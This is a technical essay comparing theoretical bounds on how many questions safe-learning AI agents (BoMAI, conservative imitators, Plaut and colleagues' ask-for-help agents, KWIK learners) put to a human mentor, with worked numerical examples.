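The conservative imitator of Cohen and colleagues has such a finite bound. It asks with the probability left over when credible candidates disagree. Given a parameter $\alpha$, a candidate is credible if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and all other candidates at least as likely. With weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and $\alpha = 0.05$, the second candidate is credible because 0.09 exceeds 5% of 0.99, but the third isn't, because 0.01 is less than 5% of 1.

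A smaller $\alpha$ makes the imitator safer but more likely to ask the mentor. The true policy $\pi^d$ stays in the credible set forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w(\pi^d)$, so the designers want $\alpha$ well below the true policy's prior weight, $w(\pi^d)$. But a smaller $\alpha$ also admits more candidate policies, which can lower but never raise the minimum probability the candidates give each action. Lower minimums leave more probability for asking.

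The main theorem on queries is

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t}\theta_t^3\ \le\ S = \frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\alpha^{3}}\left(\frac{24}{w(\pi^d)}+12\right),$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. The cube has a similar origin to BoMAI's square. A Bayesian predictor that sees every answer has a finite expected sum of squared disagreements among its top candidates. The imitator sees an answer only when it asks, which happens with probability $\theta_t$, and this supplies the third factor. In BoMAI's case the supply of information is finite without any squaring, so one extra factor gives a square. In both proofs, the price of learning only from one's own questions is a weaker guarantee about how many questions there will be.

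By Hölder's inequality, the expected query count is at most $S^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. In one proof sketch, Cohen and colleagues say that the sum of the query probabilities grows as $O(t^2)$, which is true but uninformative, since no agent can ask more than $t$ questions in $t$ steps. The proof uses the inequality with exponent 2/3.

| Agent | What is proved about the query probability | What follows for the expected count |
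|---|---|---|
| BoMAI | Squares have a finite expected sum, over episodes | At most $\sqrt{Cn}$ mentor-led episodes in $n$ |
| Mentee | Tends to zero | At most on the order of $T\ln\ln T/\ln T$, from a lemma in the proof |
| Pessimistic agent | Tends to zero | Sublinear, at an unknown speed |
| Conservative imitator | Cubes have a finite expected sum | At most $S^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ |

None of the four theorems bounds the total number of queries or shows whether the queries ever end. They also fall short of the sublinear guarantee that Plaut and colleagues require, which must hold in the worst case over environments and mentors. The constants $C$ and $S$ grow as the prior weight of the truth shrinks. On an infinite list of candidates, the weights must add up to 1, so some are arbitrarily close to zero. The theorems then give a separate bound for each mentor but no single bound for all of them.

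### A bound of 60 billion billion questions

The imitator's restaurant simulation is small enough to compare directly with the imitator's theorem. The demonstrator serves three clients of a travel agency and sends four yes-or-no features for each recommendation, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each client, each feature is "yes" with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. With 12 features in all, there are $3^{12}$, or 531,441, candidate policies. One client needs a recommendation on a quarter of all steps, and the other two on a sixteenth each. A client quits if the record of recommendations becomes more than 100 times as likely under some other pattern of tastes as under the client's own.

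An imitator with $\alpha = 10^{-14}$ asked an average of 486.75 ± 52.63 questions in 32,768 steps. No client quit in any run.

The theorem needs the number of actions, which is 17 (16 combinations of features, plus sending nothing), and the prior weight of the truth, which is 1/531,441 if the prior is uniform. Then

$$S = 17\times10^{42}\times(24\times531{,}441+12)\approx 2.2\times10^{50},$$

and the bound on the expected count is $S^{1/3}\times 32{,}768^{2/3}$, or about $6\times10^{19}$. That is roughly $10^{17}$ times the number of questions the imitator asked, and far more than the number of steps. At this horizon the theorem says nothing. It first improves on "at most one question per step" after about $2\times10^{50}$ steps.

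Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on $\alpha$ "unfortunate" and say they don't know whether anyone can improve it. They suggest starting with a period in which the demonstrator takes every action, then using the resulting posterior as the prior. If most wrong candidates make clearly different predictions, the weight on the truth rises quickly. This would help, but not enough. Even if the truth began with a weight of one half and $\alpha$ were a comfortable 0.001, $S$ would be about $10^{12}$, and the bound would be uninformative for the first trillion steps. The demonstrator would also have to answer continuously during the starting period, and a long-run query rate would not show that burst.

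A direct calculation comes much closer to the measured number. If a feature's true probability of "yes" is 1/3, each "no" doubles the odds of 1/3 against 2/3, and each "yes" halves them. Since "no" is twice as common, the odds gain one doubling per three answers on average. The imitator stops considering the wrong value when the odds reach about $10^{14}$ to 1, which takes 47 doublings, or roughly 140 answers. Three clients need about 420 answers, and somewhat more because each client takes as long as the slowest of its four features, which fits the measured average of 487 well.

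The same reasoning shows that the theorem is a poor guide to the effect of $\alpha$. Lowering $\alpha$ from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-14}$ multiplies the theorem's bound on the count by a million, but in the simulation it should raise the number of answers needed for such a feature only from about 80 to about 140. A designer who relied on the theorem would wrongly conclude that extra caution greatly increases the mentor's burden in this example.

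The theorem allows infinitely many queries, but this imitator eventually stops asking. Whenever two credible candidates disagree about the client who needs a recommendation, the query probability is at least 1/3, so the imitator keeps getting answers until they rule out one of the two. Once only one candidate is credible, the query probability is zero. The weights change only after an answer, so the other candidates cannot become credible again, and the imitator never asks again. This argument requires a finite list of clearly different candidates. If the mentor may randomise with any probability, the imitator may have to keep asking forever.

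Since the imitator asks with probability at least 1/3 whenever it is unsure about a client, it should learn even the rarer clients' tastes within about the first quarter of the run, on average. If so, the query rate of 1.5% depends mostly on the length of the run. A run twice as long would still have about 487 questions, but half the query rate. The total is therefore a better measure of this demonstrator's work than the rate, although the theorem's guarantee covers only the rate.

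### One mentor for many agents

Cohen and colleagues suggest that many instances of BoMAI could share one mentor, but this depends on how often the instances make requests at the same time, which the guarantee does not cover.

Suppose 100 instances run their episodes in parallel, and each hands over an episode with probability 0.01. A single mentor would get an average of one request per round, but if the requests are independent, two or more instances would need the mentor in 26% of rounds. To keep such clashes below 1% of rounds, the mentor could serve only about 15 instances, and would then have nothing to do in 86% of rounds. Instances that face similar problems would probably ask at similar times, which would make clashes more common.

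If two instances of BoMAI need the mentor at the same time, one can wait its turn, because no episode begins until the operator starts it. Mentee and the pessimistic agent may need an answer in the middle of a task, in an environment that doesn't pause. Sharing a mentor is therefore more realistic for BoMAI than for the other agents, and the reason is unrelated to how fast its query probability falls.

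New instances add to the mentor's load because each one starts with everything to learn, unless it inherits the answers that others have received. If one new instance starts in every round, the mentor's expected load in round $n$ equals the expected number of episodes that a single instance hands over in its first $n$. The load therefore levels off if a single instance's expected total is finite, but grows without bound if that total does, even though each instance asks less and less often.

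For example, suppose each instance hands over its $i$-th episode with probability $i^{-0.6}$, which has a finite sum of squares, and one new instance starts every 100 rounds. After 10,000 rounds there are 100 instances and about one request per round. After a million rounds there are 10,000 instances and about six requests per round. The proposal still saves labour, because each mentor serves far more instances than before, but one mentor is no longer enough.

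### Sending the mentor away

Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any margin, BoMAI's expected reward falls short of the mentor's by more than that margin in only finitely many episodes. They therefore expect that BoMAI's users will eventually be able to dismiss the mentor. They consider the loss of guaranteed improvement acceptable because the people in charge will already be satisfied by then.

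Dismissing the mentor removes the agent's protection against falling behind, as well as its prospect of getting better. The theorem doesn't establish when the last bad episode will occur, so a long series of good episodes doesn't prove that it has passed. The environment may depend on the whole history, so it can change in episode 10,001 after 10,000 similar ones. With a mentor available, a change that raised the expected information gain would also raise the chance of asking. Without one, the agent has no guarantee of keeping up with what the mentor would have done.

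Whether to accept this depends on the task. If a bad episode means a weak research proposal that the operator can reject, dismissing the mentor seems reasonable. Cohen and colleagues add that if BoMAI far outperforms people, as they expect, keeping a mentor is a small burden. That may well be right, but it is a judgement about the value of BoMAI's work. It does not depend on the theorem, since it would apply equally to an agent that asked at a constant low rate.

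Dismissing the mentor would remove part of the pessimistic agent's safety mechanism. When every plan has a worst-case value of zero, the agent has no acceptable action of its own and relies on the mentor to choose. These forced questions eventually end, but nobody can tell which one is the last.

The conservative imitator has a similar problem at every step where credible candidates disagree. In the example with the porter, it turned left with probability 0.5, turned right with probability 0.3 and asked with probability 0.2. If the porter has gone, the designers must reassign the 0.2 probability of asking. Scaling up the other two probabilities proportionally would make the robot turn left 62.5% of the time, even if the porter would have done so only half the time. Without further answers, the robot's weights would never change, and it would repeat that error at the same junction for the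 rest of the run.

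## Proofs in which the number of questions grows with the horizon

Unlike the theorems about Bayesian agents, those of Plaut and colleagues need no prior. They give a single bound on the number of questions for all mentors in a given class, but the agent has to know the length of the run in advance. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (final version 2025) deals only with safety. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (final version 2026) extends the result to reward.

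### Advice that carries over to similar situations

An agent in the real world will rarely meet exactly the same state twice, so a mentor's answer is useful only if it also applies to other states. Plaut and colleagues represent each state as a point in $n$-dimensional space and assume that advice for one point is nearly right for nearby points. They call this assumption *local generalization*.

Let $\mu_t(s,a)$ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step $t$ if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\pi^m(s)$ be the mentor's action in $s$. The assumption is that for some constant $L$ and any two states $s$ and $s'$,

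$$|\mu_t(s,\pi^m(s))-\mu_t(s,\pi^m(s'))|\le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert.$$

Both terms on the left concern state $s$, but the first uses the mentor's action for $s$ and the second uses the mentor's action for $s'$. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, a doctor says that a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is safe to ignore, and the agent then sees a 3.1 mm spot. If $L$ is 0.01 per millimetre, following the old advice adds at most 0.001 to the chance of catastrophe.

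The assumption fails if the risk jumps once a spot passes some size, say 3 mm. Plaut and colleagues reply that a better description of the state would then place the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to know $L$ or construct this description, but it does need to measure how far a new state is from the ones it has asked about. They also show that without some assumption of this kind, avoiding catastrophe is impossible even for fairly simple classes of mentor policies.

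### A default learner with two reasons to ask

The agent runs an ordinary learning algorithm, called the default learner, and keeps a list of states with the mentor's action in each. Its two settings are a distance $\varepsilon$ and an expected number $k$ of random questions. In the 2026 version, each step goes as follows.

1. The default learner proposes an action.
2. The agent finds the nearest state on its list in which the mentor took that same action. If this state is more than $\varepsilon$ away, or there is none, the agent asks, does what the mentor would do, and adds the state and the answer to its list.
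3. Otherwise the agent takes the proposed action. It still asks with probability $k/T$, to give the default learner something to learn from.

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 mm and the list contains a 2 mm spot that the doctor ignored and a 4 mm spot that the doctor referred to a specialist. The agent sees a spot of 2.05 mm. If the default learner proposes ignoring it, the agent does so, because the nearest ignored spot is 0.05 mm away. If the default learner proposes a referral, the agent asks, because the nearest referred spot is 1.95 mm away. Whether a state counts as familiar therefore depends on the proposed action.

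The default learner can be a weighted vote over a large set of candidate policies, which start with equal weights. After each random question, it multiplies the weight of every candidate that disagreed with the mentor by about 0.37, then rescales the weights. It proposes each action with a probability equal to the total weight of the candidates that favour it.

The two kinds of question are largely separate. The agent doesn't add answers to random questions to its list or use them to choose its action at that step. The default learner receives an answer about an unfamiliar state only if the random draw also selected that step for a question. This separation keeps the default learner's sample unbiased, which the proof requires, but it means the agent sometimes uses the mentor's answer for only one of the two purposes.

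### Few mistakes, each of them cheap

Since the payoffs are chances of survival, a small average regret is not enough. An agent that adds a risk of 1 in 100,000 at each of a million steps has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total added risk to tend to zero as the horizon grows.

The proof bounds the number of mistakes and how much each one adds to the risk. The agent makes a mistake only when the default learner proposes the wrong action and the state looks familiar. In that case the mentor took the proposed action in some state within $\varepsilon$ of the current one, so the mistake adds at most $L\varepsilon$ to the risk. The random questions keep the number of mistakes low by training the default learner, and that number falls as $k$ rises.

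The default learner can learn only if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that isn't too rich. One measure of richness is the VC dimension, which for two actions is the largest number of states on which the class can produce every combination of actions. The class of rules "refer every spot larger than $c$" has VC dimension 1, since no such rule refers the smaller of two spots and ignores the larger. A finite VC dimension is enough for the theorem only if the states are also somewhat random, so that cases can't keep falling exactly on the mentor's borderline. The states don't have to be random if the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure, but that dimension is infinite even for the class of spot rules.

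The learner asks only a limited number of questions about unfamiliar states. If two states prompted such questions, and in both the default learner proposed the right action and the mentor gave the same answer, then the states are more than $\varepsilon$ apart. At most a constant times $1/\varepsilon^n$ points with this spacing fit into an $n$-dimensional region. The remaining questions occur when the default learner was about to make a mistake, and there are few of those.

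### How many questions this allows

In the 2026 paper, Plaut and colleagues set $k=T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ and $\varepsilon=T^{-1/(n+1)}$. The expected query count then grows no faster than

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}},$$

multiplied by a factor that depends on the policy class, the randomness of the states and the size of the region the agent visits. An earlier version of the 2025 paper has $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, with an additional logarithm. The 2026 exponent is lower mainly because the default learner makes fewer mistakes for the same number of random questions. Doubling $n$ in the 2026 exponent gives the earlier one, so the improvement is equivalent to halving the number of dimensions.

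The table leaves out all constants and logarithms.

| Dimensions $n$ | Query rate at $T=10^6$, earlier bound | Query rate at $T=10^6$, 2026 bound | Horizon for a 1% rate, 2026 bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3.2% | $10^8$ |
| 2 | 25% | 10% | $10^{12}$ |
| 5 | 53% | 32% | $10^{24}$ |
| 10 | 72% | 53% | $10^{44}$ |

The agent asks roughly 31,600 questions in a million steps with one dimension and roughly 534,000 with ten. Halving the query rate requires a horizon 16 times as long in one dimension and about four million times as long in ten. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are "only barely sublinear" when the number of dimensions, $n$, is large.

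The agent asks with probability at least $k/T$ at every step, whatever it has learned, so its expected query count is at least $k$. The percentages in the table are therefore minimum query rates for the algorithm with these settings, unlike the bound for the conservative imitator in the restaurant simulation, which was far above the number of questions the imitator asked. Even if every state in the run were identical, the ten-dimensional agent would ask on more than half of its steps.

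Random questions also make up most of the total in one dimension. Suppose the states are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the default learner is usually right. With $T=10^6$, the spacing is 0.001. About 750 questions are enough to make every state familiar, and the other 98% are random.

The general theorem holds for any $k$ and $\varepsilon$, and choosing $k=T^{2n/(2n+1)}$ and $\varepsilon=T^{-2/(2n+1)}$ gives both the query bound and the regret bound lower growth rates than these settings do. The number of dimensions still matters much more than the tuning. In one dimension, the random questions in a million steps fall from 31,600 to 10,000. In ten dimensions they fall only from 53% of steps to 52%, and the horizon for a 1% rate is still $10^{42}$.

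The constants weaken the bound further in high dimensions. If the ten-dimensional agent visits a region one unit across, the proof's limit on questions about unfamiliar states is roughly $1{,}100\times T^{10/11}$ for each action, which exceeds the number of steps until $T$ is above $10^{33}$. That part of the bound may well be pessimistic, since the agent has to cover only the states it visits, and these might lie close to a curve or surface with far fewer dimensions. But this wouldn't change how often the agent asks random questions unless the designers changed $k$.

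### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

The 2025 paper left open whether an agent that gets only one attempt, in an environment where some actions are irreversible, could have both sublinear regret and a sublinear number of questions. The 2026 paper proves that it can, under the assumptions above and with local generalization applied to how the environment responds to actions. The agent is the same, so the same bound on questions applies.

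Bad actions can now reduce the agent's later reward by leading it to states that the mentor would never have reached. The proof handles this by choosing what counts as a "catastrophe". It can do so because the safety theorem holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, including one that gives the chance of moving into any chosen set of states. So at each step, the agent's chance of being in any set of states falls short of the mentor's by at most the safety regret $R$. Since the reward per step is between 0 and 1, being in worse states lowers the agent's reward by at most $R$ per step and $TR$ over the run. Up to a logarithmic factor, $R$ shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, so $TR$ grows sublinearly, like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$.

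This is the same exponent as for the questions. Plaut and colleagues point out that Ortner and Ryabko obtained it for regret in 2012, in a similar setting where every error was recoverable. So the slow rate seems to come mostly from having to learn about a continuous space, rather than from mistakes being irreversible.

### A mentor too intricate to learn from

The impossibility theorem in the 2025 paper concerns the worst-case regret of agents that ask too rarely when the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. In the earlier version, regret is the difference between the mentor's and the agent's chances of survival, and it tends to 1. The final version measures regret on a logarithmic scale, where it grows without limit.

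The construction needs only one dimension and two actions. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 into equal sections, and a coin toss for each section determines which action is safe there. The mentor knows all the results, but an answer about one section gives no information about any other. The wrong action carries some risk in the middle of a section and none at its edges, so the safe action can switch from one section to the next without violating local generalization.

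The number of sections must be larger than the number of questions, or the agent could ask about every section. It must also be smaller than the number of steps, because local generalization makes mistakes almost harmless when sections are too narrow. With a million sections, a million steps and $L=1$, even an agent that always chose wrongly would have at least a 61% chance of surviving.

The proof divides the run into sections, and the number of sections is the geometric mean of the number of questions and the number of steps. If an agent may ask 1,000 questions in a million steps, there are about 31,600 sections, and the agent asks no questions in at least 30,600 of them. In those sections it can only guess, and it is wrong about half the time. Each wrong action adds an average risk of about 1 in 126,000 when $L=1$. These risks add up to about 3.8 over the whole run, so the agent has about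 a 2% chance of surviving.

The theorem covers a bounded total as well as a vanishing rate, since a bounded total is also sublinear. Designers who face such a mentor can't avoid the problem by changing the limit on questions, unless they let the agent keep asking on a fixed fraction of its steps. But few real mentors behave as if they had tossed a separate coin for each of 31,600 kinds of case, and the theorem doesn't show how many questions an ordinary mentor would face.

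### Self-sufficient between runs, not within one

Plaut and colleagues prove that the rate of questions is lower when the planned run is longer. Their theorem compares runs of different planned lengths and does not show that the mentor gets fewer questions as a single run goes on. They suggest such a decline in a summary for general readers, where they write that the agent avoids catastrophe "while gradually becoming self-sufficient".

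Within one run, only the questions about unfamiliar states become less frequent. The chance of a random question stays at $k/T$ throughout. Suppose the one-dimensional agent takes one step per second. In a run of a million steps, or 11.6 days, the mentor gets a random question every 32 seconds on average until the end. In a run of 100 million steps, or a little over three years, the mentor gets one every 100 seconds on average throughout. The query rate in the longer run is only 1%, but a mentor who has to answer a question every 100 seconds can't do much else.

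A longer horizon can also mean more questions at the start, even when the overall query rate is lower. With $T=10^8$ the agent uses a spacing of 0.0001, so almost every early state is unfamiliar. If the states are evenly spread, it asks on about 900 of its first 1,000 steps, compared with about half of them when $T=10^6$. In ten dimensions, even the agent with $T=10^6$ asks on more than nine in ten of its first 10,000 steps.

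Such a guarantee is called *fixed-horizon* because the agent needs $T$ to choose its settings. An *anytime* guarantee holds at every step of a single run that may continue indefinitely. BoMAI's bound on mentor-led episodes is anytime, since it holds after any number of episodes in the same run. That is much closer to what people usually mean by becoming self-sufficient.

### Restarting with longer and longer horizons

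The standard way to turn a fixed-horizon algorithm into an anytime one is the *doubling trick*. The agent divides its run into phases of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 steps and so on. At the start of each phase it restarts the algorithm, using the length of that phase as the horizon.

The chance of a random question then falls in stages. In one dimension, it is 6.3% in the phase of 65,536 steps, 3.1% in the phase of about a million steps, and 1.6% in the phase of about 17 million. By the end of a phase, the agent has asked about 47% more random questions than if it had known the full horizon from the start. In ten dimensions, the excess is about 7%, but the chance falls by only 3% from one phase to the next.

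If the agent throws away its list at each restart, nearly every state becomes unfamiliar again, so the questions also cluster at the start of each phase. In one dimension with evenly spread states, the mentor answers about four questions in the last hundred steps before the million-step phase and at least 90 in the next hundred. These bursts grow longer from phase to phase, although they take up a shrinking fraction of the run. The mentor knows when they will come and could arrange extra help. A designer could also avoid most of each burst by keeping the old list, since the mentor's policy doesn't change and the old answers remain correct.

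Plaut and colleagues write that standard doubling tricks remove the need to know $T$. This is true for the default learner on its own, which needs only sublinear regret. They say the same of the full algorithm, but restarting weakens its safety guarantee. In the first short phases the agent uses a large $\varepsilon$ and runs some risk of catastrophe, and later caution cannot remove that risk from the total. Ignoring logarithms, the bounds for all phases add up to about 6.3 times the first phase's bound in one dimension and 32 times in ten dimensions. The total therefore stays below a constant but does not tend to zero.

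Starting with a long first phase makes this constant smaller, which may be good enough in practice but not for the final theorem about reward. If the agent has a 1% chance of falling into a permanent trap during the early phases, it loses on average about 1% of all the reward it could have earned afterwards, so its regret grows in proportion to $T$. The fixed-horizon agent avoids this because a longer planned run makes it more careful from the first step. With the doubling trick, the query rate falls within a single run, but the agent is no longer guaranteed to do nearly as well as the mentor in the long run.

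### Dimensions, detectors and doing without a mentor

Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest giving the agent recorded examples before it starts, so that it wouldn't have to learn about the whole space by asking. This could greatly reduce the number of questions about unfamiliar states. To reduce the number of random questions too, the designers would have to train the default learner on the examples and then lower $k$.

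Choosing how to describe states is a harder problem. A description with few numbers keeps $n$ small, but may place a harmless case next to a dangerous one, which violates local generalization. Adding detail can separate the two cases, but it usually raises $n$ and therefore the number of questions.

The agent must also measure distances perfectly, which Plaut and colleagues compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. No such detector exists, and the errors of a real one would affect the mentor as well as safety. If a detector wrongly flagged 2% of familiar states, the agent would ask the mentor questions on about 2% of steps however long the run lasted, so the query rate would not vanish.

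*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor altogether. It argues that a capable mentor can be costly or impractical at scale, and studies an agent that may decline to act instead of asking. The paper proves sublinear regret when the inputs are independent draws from one distribution, though the bound again depends exponentially on the number of dimensions. If every input is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to explore, and sublinear regret is impossible. Declining does little harm if the task can go undone, but if a person has to take over each case the agent declines, that person has much the same workload as a mentor.

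## Proofs that cap the total or the number per episode

Plaut and colleagues' agent asks more questions when its planned run is longer, because it has to cover a continuous space of states more finely. If an agent only has to tell a limited number of possibilities apart, a proof can cap its questions at a number that doesn't depend on the length of the run.

### Ruling out candidates

Suppose the mentor follows one of $N$ deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in the same state. The agent knows the $N$ candidates but not which one is the mentor's. At each step it looks at the candidates that fit every answer so far. If they all choose the same action, the agent takes it. This must be the mentor's action, because the mentor's policy is one of them. If they disagree, the agent asks and rules out every candidate that chose differently from the mentor. Each question rules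 out at least one candidate, so the agent asks at most $N-1$ questions and never makes a mistake.

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, illustrate this with a bar. One patron starts a fight on every visit unless another, the peacemaker, is also there. The owner doesn't know who either of them is and wants to predict from who is present whether there will be a fight. With 20 patrons there are about a million possible crowds, and an owner who learned about each crowd separately might need an answer for every one. But there are only 20 × 19 = 380 ways to assign the two roles, so an owner who eliminates the assignments that each answer rules out needs at most 379 answers. The cap depends on the number of possible rules, regardless of how many situations the learner may meet.

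In the worst case, each answer removes only one candidate. This can happen because the agent doesn't choose the states it meets. Suppose a doctor refers every spot above a certain size, and there are 1,024 candidate cutoffs. If the spots arrive in increasing order of size, each spot the doctor ignores rules out only one candidate. An agent that could choose its own examples would start in the middle and finish after ten questions.

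An agent could instead never ask and always follow the majority of the remaining candidates. Lecture notes from the University of British Columbia call this the halving algorithm. Whenever the majority is wrong, the agent can cross out at least half of the remaining candidates. With 1,024 candidates, it makes at most $\log_2 1{,}024 = 10$ mistakes, whereas elimination may need 1,023 questions.

The halving algorithm sees the correct action after every step. If a mentor supplies it, the mentor answers at all $T$ steps, so a bound of ten mistakes does not necessarily mean less work for the mentor than 1,023 questions. The bound also holds if the agent learns only about its mistakes, but something has to reveal them. A robot that takes a wrong corridor may find out when it reaches a locked door. A wrong diagnosis may go unnoticed unless a doctor checks every case, and the bound of ten leaves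 out nearly all of that work.

### A general standard for "I don't know"

Li and colleagues turned the guarantee behind elimination into a framework called KWIK, short for "knows what it knows". At each step the learner receives an input and returns either a prediction or "I don't know". It sees the correct output, perhaps with noise, only when it answers "I don't know". If a mentor provides that output, each "I don't know" is a query.

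With probability at least $1-\delta$, every prediction a KWIK learner makes during a run must be within $\varepsilon$ of the truth. The number of "I don't know" answers must also stay below a cap $B(\varepsilon,\delta)$, however long the run lasts. Both conditions must hold even if an adversary picks the inputs, which makes the framework suitable for agents whose actions affect which states they meet next.

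One of the paper's examples has infinitely many hypotheses and a cap of three queries. Suppose a robot has to predict its straight-line distance to a charging point at an unknown location, which is actually (3, 4). At (0, 0) it returns "I don't know" and learns that the distance is 5, so the charging point lies on a circle of radius 5 around (0, 0). At (6, 0) it asks again, and the answer is also 5. The two circles cross at (3, 4) and (3, −4). The robot can now predict the distance from anywhere on the line through its first two positions, because the two possible locations are equally far from each point on that line. At (3, 0), for instance, it correctly returns 4. At (3, 1) the possible distances are 3 and 5, so it asks a third time. The answer leaves only one possible location, so the robot never needs to ask again.

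Li and colleagues require the cap to hold even if none of the learner's hypotheses is true, although the learner's predictions may then be wrong. The cap therefore limits the mentor's work even when the learner most needs help.

A KWIK learner, which must never be wrong, can need a very large number of questions. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum) considers a class in which exactly one of $2^n$ inputs is positive. Suppose the inputs are 20-digit binary codes and the positive one is dangerous. A learner that assumes every code is harmless makes one mistake and then knows the answer. A KWIK learner has to ask about every new code until it finds the dangerous one, which can take 1,048,575 questions. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes KWIK as a case in which a mistake carries an infinite penalty and a question a finite one. On that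 view, a million questions are worth asking if the dangerous code would destroy a hospital, but not if it would only cause a minor fault.

### Fewer questions in exchange for mistakes

Between these extremes, designers can allow a few mistakes. Suppose an agent with 1,024 candidates may make one mistake. In the simplest version of Sayedi and colleagues' method, the agent asks only when at least 32 candidates disagree with the majority, and otherwise follows the majority. Each question then removes at least 32 candidates, so there can be at most 32 questions before the first mistake. If the agent follows the majority and is wrong, fewer than 32 candidates remain, and ordinary elimination needs at most 30 more questions.

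Allowing $k$ mistakes reduces the cap to $(k+1)N^{1/(k+1)}$. With 1,024 candidates, the cap is 64 questions for one mistake, 30 for two and 22 for three. Adjusting the threshold after every answer lowers the one-mistake cap to about 45. Allowing ten mistakes removes the need for questions, as in the halving algorithm. Most of the saving comes from allowing the first mistake.

These models have two limitations for measuring a mentor's burden. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (2021) points out that they require feedback whether or not the learner abstains, so somebody or something still has to reveal the mistakes. It also points out that KWIK treats abstaining as a temporary phase. In the paper's own setting, even the benchmark rule may abstain regularly. If one X-ray in a hundred is ambiguous to every rule the agent could learn, a cap on total queries eventually forces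 the agent to guess on them.

A cap may also be impossible because there are too many candidates. If the doctor's cutoff can be any real number, an adversary can always present a spot between the largest the doctor has ignored and the smallest the doctor has referred. An agent that must never be wrong then has to ask every time.

Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, study a less hostile case, in which some inputs are random draws from a fixed distribution and an adversary inserts the others. If the learner knows the distribution and the class has VC dimension 1, as the spot rules do, it makes at most 48 mistakes in a million steps and abstains on at most two of the random inputs on average. If it doesn't know the distribution, and the adversary has to plan the insertions in advance, the best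 achievable balance is on the order of $\sqrt{T}$ mistakes and $\sqrt{T}$ abstentions. In the worst case, keeping the mistakes bounded would require abstentions to grow almost in proportion to $T$.

This model doesn't count abstentions on inserted inputs, so even the figure of two doesn't cap calls to a person. That suits the paper's main example, a processor that guesses which branch a program will take and waits when it abstains, but not a mentor, who might have to deal with half a million uncounted strange cases.

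### Mentors who randomise

With a deterministic mentor, one answer settles what the mentor would do in that state. If the porter turns left at a junction with some fixed probability $p$, one answer settles very little. Li and colleagues handle this case by asking $n$ times and using the fraction of left turns as the estimate. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that this fraction differs from $p$ by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ gives

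$$n=\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

The agent needs about 738 answers to get within 0.05 of $p$ with 95% confidence, and about 18,444 to get within 0.01, because five times the precision takes 25 times as many answers. For 50 junctions with unrelated probabilities, the agent needs a little more confidence at each one to be 95% sure of all of them. At a precision of 0.05, this raises the cap to about 1,520 answers per junction, or 76,000 in total.

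The total number of queries is finite only because the agent is allowed to stop with a small error. After any finite number of answers, slightly different values of $p$ remain plausible, and an agent that stops asking can no longer correct its estimate. If it must eventually match every possible $p$ exactly, it has to ask infinitely often. A designer who wants a bounded total therefore has to decide how much error to accept.

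Often the agent doesn't need the exact probability, because it only has to find the action that the mentor prefers. If the porter turns left 70% of the time, 38 answers are enough to identify the preferred direction with 95% confidence. At 51%, it takes about 15,000. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, prove a general result of this kind. They define the *margin* as the gap in probability between the mentor's most likely action and the next most likely. If the margin is always at least $\varepsilon$ and the agent considers finitely many models of the mentor, the number of queries is at most on the order of

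$$\frac{\mathfrak{E}\,\ln N}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $N$ is the number of models and $\mathfrak{E}$, the *eluder dimension*, measures how many inputs in a row can each reveal something new. Apart from logarithmic factors, the horizon doesn't appear. For a finite class $\mathfrak{E}$ is at most $N-1$, the same number as in elimination.

Each step with a smaller margin adds one to the bound. If the mentor is exactly undecided at 1% of junctions, the bound allows questions on 1% of steps forever. These questions would be wasted, since neither action is better by the mentor's standard. A designer could avoid them by telling the agent to stop asking once it has shown that the margin is small.

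### Delegation over an infinite run

Kosoy extends elimination to mentors who randomise and environments with traps. The agent starts with $N$ hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the mentor's policy. At regular intervals it samples one hypothesis according to their current probabilities and tries to follow the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor has some chance of taking that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the agent takes the action, which must be safe because Kosoy assumes that the mentor never enters a trap. Otherwise, it delegates the step to the mentor. It also discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold $\eta$.

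This threshold limits the total. When the agent delegates because its planned action might be unsafe, the mentor would never take that action under at least one remaining hypothesis, but sometimes would under the one that the agent is following. Both hypotheses have a probability of at least $\eta$, so the agent learns at least some minimum amount, on average, from watching the mentor. It can expect to learn at most $\ln N$ in total, which limits how often it can delegate. BoMAI, the Bayesian agent that hands whole episodes to its mentor, can also learn only a finite amount, but it may ask even when it expects to learn almost nothing, so its proof limits only the sum of squared probabilities.

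Let $D$ be the number of delegations over an infinite run, and let $q$ be a lower limit on the mentor's chance of taking an optimal action. Averaged over the $N$ hypotheses, Kosoy's theorem gives

$$\Pr[D>K]\le C\left(\eta N+\frac{\ln N}{K\eta}\Big(\frac{1}{q}+|\mathcal{A}|\Big)\right),$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $C$ is an unspecified constant. Take 16 hypotheses, two actions, $q = 0.1$ and $C = 1$, and set $\eta$ so that the first term is 1%. The second term is then 1% when $K$ is about 5.3 million. With 16 deterministic candidates, elimination would need at most 15 questions.

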